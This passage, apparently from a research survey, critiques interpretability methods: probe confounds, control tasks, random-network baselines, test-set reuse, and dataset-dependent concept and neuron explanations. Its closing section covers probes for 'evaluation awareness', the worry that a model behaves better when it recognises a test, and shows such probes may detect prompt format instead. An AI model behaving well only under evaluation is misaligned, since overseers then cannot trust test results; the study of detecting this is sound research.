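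If $z$ always equals $y$, then $x = y(u + 3v)$, and no method can tell the concept from the confound. Labelling the examples for truth or for familiar wording would produce the same dataset, so any algorithm would return the same probe. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists a spurious feature perfectly correlated with the label among the problems that curating the data can't fix. Perfect agreement can also arise by chance in a small dataset. If the true rate of agreement is 95%, about one in five samples of 32 examples will contain no disagreement.

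The problem seems to extend beyond two-dimensional toy examples to real models. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that classifier-based concept vectors often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients that probes give to SAE latents with the effects of steering along those latents. The steering effect was typically a few percent of the coefficient, while the term for omitted variables, which plays the role of $z$ here, was about as large as the coefficient.

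### Control tasks

A probe may also learn the task by itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this *control task*.

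A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

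Selectivity also changed a comparison between layers. The third row below comes from a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | One hidden layer: accuracy | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |

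Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, which are hardly more accurate than probes on random weights. But layer 2 clearly has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read in layer 1, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and takes a high value to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The two-dimensional example shows why this claim is too strong. A linear probe on two dimensions can't do much better than chance on random labels, so even the confounded probe has a selectivity of about 45 points. A control task with random labels measures how much a probe can memorise but, like the shuffled labels that Abdelwahab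 and colleagues used, can't detect a confound.

A control works better when it is designed around a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch them in elsewhere. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

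The same method works on the toy data. If we shuffle the truth labels among examples with the same $z$, difference-in-means still scores 95%, so its selectivity is zero. Logistic regression in the noiseless case scores 100% on the real labels and about 95% on the shuffled ones. Its five points of selectivity come from the examples in which truth and wording disagree. The method requires the researcher to suspect the confound beforehand and be able to label it.

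*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe learns random tags, the control task, without help from the representation. The paper's method was the most selective in its other tests, but it scored 74% on the control task, which made it look the least selective. A representation that encodes word identity contains information the control task requires, so success on that task depends partly on the representation.

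### Can activations contain more than the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once we know the representation. Processing a variable can't add information about the label, a result called the data-processing inequality. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If every sentence also produces different activations, as Pimentel and colleagues assume for the language model BERT, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they can't contain less either. The two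 amounts are equal.

This holds whether or not the network has learned anything. The activations for "The city of Baghdad is in China" contain exactly as much information about its truth as the sentence does, and so do those of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. On this view, a probe that finds linguistic structure is no different from one that learns the task, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity, since the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table and they see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising well.

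Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show the limits of the theorem. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because they determine which word is present. But the estimates were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish BERT was 4.2% behind. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. That is a good explanation, and it implies that the amount of information present and the amount a probe can extract are different things. They acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

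*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers one. An encrypted message has high mutual information with an enemy's plans, but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. The paper therefore restricts the observer to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as linear probes, and defines

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

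where each term on the right is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve, without and with access to $X$. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow with processing, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, because a network may turn information that was hard to use into a form that is easy to use. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in another way, by how briefly one can encode the labels given the representation, which counts the effort of finding a good probe as well as its final accuracy.

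These replies seem enough to defend probing, but they change what a result means. A successful linear probe shows that the label is easy to read from the activations. To show that the model made it easy, we also need to know how easy the label was to read from the words. Garg's classifiers, which used only the wording of published datasets, provide that comparison.

*Conditional probing* (2021) combines the two measurements. It trains one probe on a baseline $B$ alone and another on the baseline together with the activations, and treats the improvement as the activations' contribution. In the toy example, the label carries one bit of information. Knowing $z$ leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the truth direction can add at most 0.29 bits beyond the confound. When $z$ always equals $y$, the truth direction can add nothing.

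### Dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that appeared active under the standard analysis of the time. They had tested so many points in the brain that some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against specific alternatives.

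Their basic test for a probe is simple. Train it on the real network and record its accuracy $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then replace the network's weights with random ones, train a new probe, and repeat this $B$ times. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues used 100 in each of three experiments:

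- Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.
- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation from the word embeddings alone in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Random layers above the embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly.

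They caution that BERT's other layers do contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after random processing, so guessing is too weak a baseline.

This test would catch the confound in the toy example if $z$ were a matter of surface wording, because a probe on a random network could detect it too. It would miss a confound that the model had to learn, such as how likely a statement sounds. The probe would then do better on the trained network than on random ones and pass the test, although it doesn't detect truth. Méloux and colleagues list other alternatives, including shuffled labels and partly trained networks, and say that different ones suit different questions. One of them, rotating the activations at random, doesn't affect an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

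They separate this kind of ambiguity from sampling error, and call a question *identifiable* if only one answer fits the evidence. Interventions don't guarantee identifiability either. In one of their examples, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing $A$ changes nothing, and neither does removing $B$, so "only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" both fit. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 resolves the ambiguity, because the output becomes 1 whichever unit the researcher sets.

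Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes so far in interpretability, such as limits on a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies under other names. This is their answer to the objection that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. They exempt exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. The exemption seems reasonable for a first paper on a concept, but less so once others download the paper's vector and use it as a detector.

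### How repeated use inflates scores

A test set with no confounds at all can still mislead if enough people use it. Suppose a benchmark has 300 test items, and 20 methods that would each be right 80% of the time on unlimited data. Chance moves each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{300}} \approx 0.023.$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 methods should therefore score about 84.3%, which overstates its performance by about four points. With 200 methods, the gap would be about six points.

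The gap is smaller if the methods make the same mistakes. When every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the gap is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to about two points. Probes trained on the same examples from the same model probably do make many of the same mistakes. But a two-point lead on 300 items would still be weak evidence that one method is better.

If researchers fix their $k$ methods before seeing any scores, they can correct for testing them all on the same items. The chance that any of the measured accuracies is off by more than $\varepsilon$ on $n$ test items is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^{2}n}$, so the likely error grows only with the square root of $\log k$. The bound fails when they choose each new method based on earlier scores, because the methods then depend on the test items. The resulting error, called adaptive overfitting, can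 be much larger.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. A competitor who has never seen the questions submits $k$ lists of random yes/no answers for $n$ items, keeps the lists that score better than half, and takes a majority vote on each item. Each kept list beats chance only slightly, but the vote combines these small advantages. The gap between apparent and true accuracy grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$. On 300 items, 300 random submissions should produce an apparent accuracy of about 70%.

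Something similar can happen even when a researcher is honest and appears careful. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, all random noise. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. The score was inflated because the analyst used the same held-out data to choose the features and to test the classifier. A researcher who selected SAE latents in this way would have the same problem.

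### What protection would require

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, *Thresholdout*, that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. The analyst, who has the training data, submits a classifier. The algorithm computes its accuracy on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold plus random noise. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training accuracy, so the analyst learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

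Most of Thresholdout's answers reveal almost nothing about the held-out set, so the set can be reused for much longer. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of the number of examples. In the experiment with random noise, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

But the proven guarantee is of little use for concept datasets. The theorem's constants require about 4.5 million held-out examples to answer 20 questions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that these constants aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser settings. The guarantee also covers only new data from the same source. If a confound matches the label in 95% of that source, Thresholdout will correctly report that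 a probe that detects the confound instead of the concept is 95% accurate.

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* has the narrower aim of keeping the best score on a leaderboard accurate. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Only a limited number of such improvements fit between the worst and best possible scores, so the published scores reveal little about the test data. For $k$ submissions scored on $n$ items, the error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and no method can do better than order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$. On 300 items, the upper bound is again too loose to guarantee an accurate score.

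They also tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, because the contestants had barely overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder. The leading entries also had highly correlated errors. Only two of the nine entries ranked just below the top one had significantly different scores from it after a correction for multiple tests.

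Both schemes need a host that controls access. For the Ladder, the host publishes the test items, keeps the labels secret and scores submissions. It also has to stop people from opening extra accounts, since *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Secret labels would do little to protect a dataset of true and false statements, because anyone can look up the facts, such as which country Baghdad is in. The host would have to hide the statements too, and run submitted probes on its own copy of the model.

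*probelab* puts the truth and refusal datasets on the user's computer with their labels, so neither scheme can protect them. The remaining remedy is to collect fresh test examples whenever earlier results have influenced the method. Dwork and colleagues call this the only safe approach known before theirs.

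## Experiments that change the dataset and keep the model fixed

Collecting new examples helps little if the explanation depends on which examples a researcher collects. One way to test for this is to explain the same model twice with the same method, using a different dataset each time. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this for an image classifier in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* and got very different explanations from two standard datasets.

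### One classifier, two sets of photographs

The model was a ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets were ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden.

The first of three methods explains a whole class. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels of each photograph (bed present, sofa absent), with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The concepts with the largest weights are the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten scene classes at random, including these four:

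| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

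The network looks sensible in the ADE20k column, but someone who saw only the Pascal column might conclude that it is badly broken and recognises hockey arenas by toys and roads.

The second method, Network Dissection, names single units, and changing the dataset changed many of those names. In the network's last layer before the output, 123 units passed the usual cutoff of 0.04 on both ADE20k and Pascal. The number that got very different names is 60 in the main text but 69 in the supplement, which lists them all. Unit 239, for example, is labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Some of the listed pairs are more closely related, such as car and bus, or sea and boat.

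For the third method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), Ramaswamy and colleagues used logistic regression to find a vector for each of 32 concepts in each dataset. The vectors classified well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular. Their mean cosine was 0.087, which corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. This figure is from a table in the paper and agrees with the mean of the 32 values in the supplement, 0.0875. The paper's text gives the average as 0.078, which is the median. "Ceiling" had the highest cosine, at 0.267, and three concepts had slightly negative cosines.

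These vectors have 512 entries, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The average is therefore only slightly higher than chance would produce.

### Innocent explanations

A correct method could give different explanations on the two datasets because they differ in what they show and how often, so these results don't prove that the explanations are wrong. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The same type of scene can also look different. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

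How much a difference in base rates matters depends on the method. In an ordinary logistic regression, making dogs more common changes only the offset $b$, as long as the pictures with dogs and the pictures without them look the same as before. Going from 0.5% to 12.0% raises $b$ by

$$\log\frac{0.12}{0.88} - \log\frac{0.005}{0.995} \approx 3.3$$

and leaves the concept vector where it was. Base rates alone therefore can't explain the low cosines.

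Changing the dataset can change the names that Network Dissection gives to units, because it marks 0.5% of locations for each unit whatever the dataset contains. If a concept covers only 0.02% of the total area, the best possible score is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, even for a unit that finds every pixel of the concept. A unit that perfectly detects a rare concept will therefore miss the cutoff for getting a name or be named after something more common.

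A unit may also respond to several unrelated things. If unit 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, each dataset's label for it is correct but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by also scoring each of the 69 units on the other dataset's label. Only seven units passed the cutoff for both labels in the same dataset, and the researchers concluded that multiple meanings were not the reason the labels differed.

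That check can fail when the two datasets use different names for the same object. For 25 of the 69 units, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane", "train" or "tvmonitor", and all 25 score exactly 0.0 for it on ADE20k. This is probably because ADE20k uses other labels, such as "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". If so, the zeros reflect missing labels and don't show whether the units respond to those objects. The score of a unit's best label is still an upper limit on its score for any other label in that dataset. Unit 257 scores 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal, and its best ADE20k label is "tent" at 0.042, so it can't have scored higher than that for "autobus". But unit 446 scores 0.193 for "pool table" on ADE20k and 0.086 for "tvmonitor" on Pascal, so it could also respond to televisions in ADE20k, and the check would have missed it.

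The near-perpendicular vectors are the hardest result to interpret, because both can be good classifiers of a concept that the network represents in exactly the same way each time. Suppose that a chair in the picture always shifts the activation by 2 along each of two perpendicular directions, $u$ and $v$. In dataset A, everything else in the pictures adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 along $u$ and 5 along $v$. In dataset B it is the other way round. The best linear classifier divides each shift by the variance of the noise, which gives

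$$\theta_A \propto u + 0.04v, \qquad \theta_B \propto 0.04u + v.$$

The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.08, about what Ramaswamy and colleagues measured. Each vector has an AUROC of 0.93 on its own dataset but only 0.62 on the other, so the vectors are not interchangeable.

Testing each real vector on the other dataset would show whether something like this happened, but the paper gives AUROCs only for each vector's own dataset. It also lacks a baseline for sampling error. A concept present in 1% of Pascal's images has about 60 positive training examples, from which the regression must estimate 512 weights. Two vectors fitted on random halves of Pascal might also have a low cosine similarity.

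Whatever its cause, the low cosine is a problem for any use of the vectors beyond classification. TCAV, for example, measures how much a class score changes as the activation moves along the concept vector, and moving the activation along one of these vectors hardly moves it along the other.

### Hard concepts and long explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a second problem with these datasets, which is that the concepts are typically harder to detect than the classes they are meant to explain. If a network recognises a bedroom by first detecting a bed, beds should be easier to detect than bedrooms. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18 and compared the results with how well the classes were recognised. They used normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks positive examples near the top and is adjusted for how rare those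 examples are. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scenes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

The pattern also held within single explanations. Another method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, explained the scene "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. For each of the ten scenes examined, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene.

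The comparison somewhat favours the classes. Training adjusted all of the scene network's weights to recognise scenes, but only one layer for each concept classifier, in some cases with barely more than ten positive examples. A network could also combine weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a confident prediction of "bathroom" without detecting any of them well. The result therefore casts doubt on the simple account that the network first detects the objects and then infers the room, but it doesn't refute these explanations.

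Large datasets such as Broden also encourage long explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to see how many concepts people can handle. Most participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, watched the resulting scores for four scenes, and guessed which scene the network had predicted. One group saw ten example images per scene instead of concepts.

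| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When asked to trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32. The limit rests mainly on that preference, because the prediction task tested no more than 32 concepts and accuracy hadn't fallen at that point. In that task, participants took almost three times as long with 32 concepts as with eight, and the extra concepts didn't improve their predictions.

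### One BERT neuron in four kinds of text

A year earlier, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had reported a similar surprise with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT and took the final activation of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, calling each of the activation's 768 entries a neuron. The sentences came from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

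In the Quora dataset, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences were historical statements that began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron with confidence.

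Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked two annotators to look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether a set was a neuron's top ten or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets and 14% of the random ones. Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

They also tried random directions in the activation space, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets of top sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning, because an arbitrary mixture of neurons produces one just as often.

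Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the sources occupy regions of the activation space distinct enough that a linear classifier can usually identify which source a sentence came from. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 30 in 52.

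Their evidence for the second cause is thin. They compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both overlaps are tiny. Unusual sentences also contribute. The 1% of Quora sentences that lie furthest from the rest account for 48% of all top activations, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. Removing these outliers didn't eliminate the illusion.

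Some directions did keep their meaning across sources. For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by a neuron's value, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any single source, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed, but only about 1.6% passed with the same trend in all four sources. Random orderings would almost never produce this agreement, so these regularities are real, but they are a small fraction of those found in any one source. The words that passed most often were mostly ones such as "can", "is" and "are", but they also included "god".

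A natural response is to use more varied text from the start. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it draws prompts from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and studies only neurons that promote a particular next word. It found that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile. This variety helps, but two sources would not have been enough to determine what neuron 221 responds to, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest values in only one kind of text.

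### The argument over neurons in 2026

By late 2026 researchers were again arguing that individual neurons can be understood. They mean the hidden units inside a model's layers, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the entries of a sentence's final activation. The BERT result therefore doesn't refute the new claims, but it does suggest how to test them.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles. Cammarata adds that the figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

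Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also let a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

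Four days later, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) replied in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the distribution of prompts behind such results is "of paramount importance". People want interpretability in order to anticipate behaviour they haven't yet seen, so a description that fits familiar text proves little. Testingthewaters asks what Goodfire's data contained and proposes five harder kinds of text: invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts and similar documents that training has emphasised, and attempts to make a model misbehave. Testingthewaters also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

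The post reports no experiment, so it shows only that Goodfire's conclusion might depend on the prompts. The concern still seems right for the 95% figure, because telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every western state. Passages about Utah would be a better test. The synthetic passages partly address the concern, because they show that a description can be used to write text outside the corpus that strongly activates the neuron. But an agent that writes text to fit a description won't find text that activates the neuron for some other reason.

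Two weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), provided some evidence that the choice of inputs matters. It examined how selective neurons are in two other mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the model's router had sent to them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the inputs first. The post includes no test on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on the token's identity.

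Judging a neuron by what it adds to the model's output depends less on the choice of text, because the neuron's output weights are the same for every prompt. Shone and Dunlap (2026) take this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and list the BERT illusion among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent when judged by its inputs, but it adds the same name in both cases. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result still depends partly on the dataset, because the sample has to come from some set of prompts.

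### Matching the dataset to the model

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dataset that resembles the model's training data, and they give a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the last layer of the scene classifier and retrained it to copy the original predictions, using only the images in one dataset. The copy agreed with the original 75.7% of the time on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model each dataset can explain, which is a little too strong because the original last layer would score 100% on either. The shortfall does show how poorly the images determine that layer, which is a reason for caution when interpreting results such as the toys in the hockey arena.

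The advice makes sense for explaining what one model does on ordinary inputs, but it is hard to apply. They admit that so few large datasets have concept labels that researchers mostly have to use Broden or CUB. A dataset that matches the training data will also repeat its correlations. If nearly every bed in the training photographs stands in a bedroom, matched photographs can't show whether the network distinguishes beds from bedrooms. Matched text would also include little of the gibberish and few of the glitch tokens that testingthewaters wants to see.

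The larger problem is that matched datasets make networks harder to compare. Bau and colleagues could rank networks by how many of their units got names because every network saw the same images. If each network had its own matched dataset, a difference in the count could come from the network or from the labels. The same choice arises with SAEs. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained one SAE on the Pile and another on chat data, both for the same layer of a small Qwen chat model, and concluded that it now seems "much less likely" that an SAE can be trained once and reused for any task.

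Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets instead, which is easier to combine with a shared standard. A group can keep Broden for comparing networks, add a dataset matched to the network it wants to explain, and publish both sets of labels. It shouldn't discard a direction just because the labels disagree, since a direction that tracks a concept only in Quora questions is still useful to someone who studies Quora questions, as long as its label includes that restriction.

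## Experiments that separate a concept from its surface cues

Swapping datasets can show that a result depends on the data, but not which feature of the data is responsible. To identify that feature, researchers need examples that contain the concept or its usual cue, but not both, such as a bed outside a bedroom. These examples are rare in ordinary data, so someone usually has to make them.

### Benchmark questions and chat messages

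Safety researchers worry that a language model may behave better in a test than in real use. They call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness* and often look for it with a probe trained on activations from test prompts and ordinary requests. Devbunova (2026) objects in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that the test prompts usually come from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from chats. Many benchmark prompts have lettered answer options, while people write to chatbots in free form. A researcher could easily mistake a probe that detects lettered options for one that detects testing.

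Devbunova therefore treated context (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual) as separate variables, and filled all four combinations:

| Format | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

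DeepSeek-V3, a language model, did the rewriting. Its instructions were to keep the user's original task and leave out the answer and any mention of an evaluation.

Length was another possible cue, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median chat message had 113. To match lengths, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of chat messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. In the rewritten questions, DeepSeek sometimes filled in the "Answer:" field. A probe trained on benchmark questions and chats classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The answers had hidden part of the effect of format, presumably because genuine benchmark prompts don't include them.

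The probes are logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and unaltered chat messages, as is usual. She trained the crossed probe on 80% of the data in all four cells and tested it on the rest. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24. Other layers gave similar figures.

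| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Crossed | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

With the four cells weighted equally, the standard probe is 51% accurate and the crossed probe is 98% accurate. When DeepSeek rewrote the chat messages in a formal tone without the benchmark layout, the standard probe still classified almost all of them as real use, so it responds to layout rather than formality.

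It is less clear whether the standard probe made mistakes, because the labels record only where a prompt came from. A person shown a chat message rewritten as a four-option question would probably also guess that it came from an exam. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each MuTual dialogue, which contains little that anyone could recognise as a test, and calls this cell an approximation.

The crossed probe's success is open to a similar doubt. Both real-use cells derive from ShareGPT and neither test cell does, so the probe could succeed by learning what ShareGPT messages are like. It could also learn to tell DeepSeek's questions from the original benchmark questions, and lines of dialogue from requests to a chatbot. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the chat messages, because the length matching covered only the standard contrast. Testing on held-out prompts from the same four sources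 can't rule out these explanations.

The study also covers only one 8-billion-parameter model. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, have since tested many more models on the dataset. When the models classified the prompts themselves, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts and 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, and the best of 32 runs reached only 0.622. They also trained probes on a separate set of contrasting prompts and tested them on Devbunova's data in ten Gemma models. Each model's best layer scored between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over its layers was between 0.46 and 0.60.

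This is good evidence that other models also rely on format. But all of those runs used the dataset's labels, so a model was marked wrong if it classified the first line of a conversation as not a test. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to the labels.

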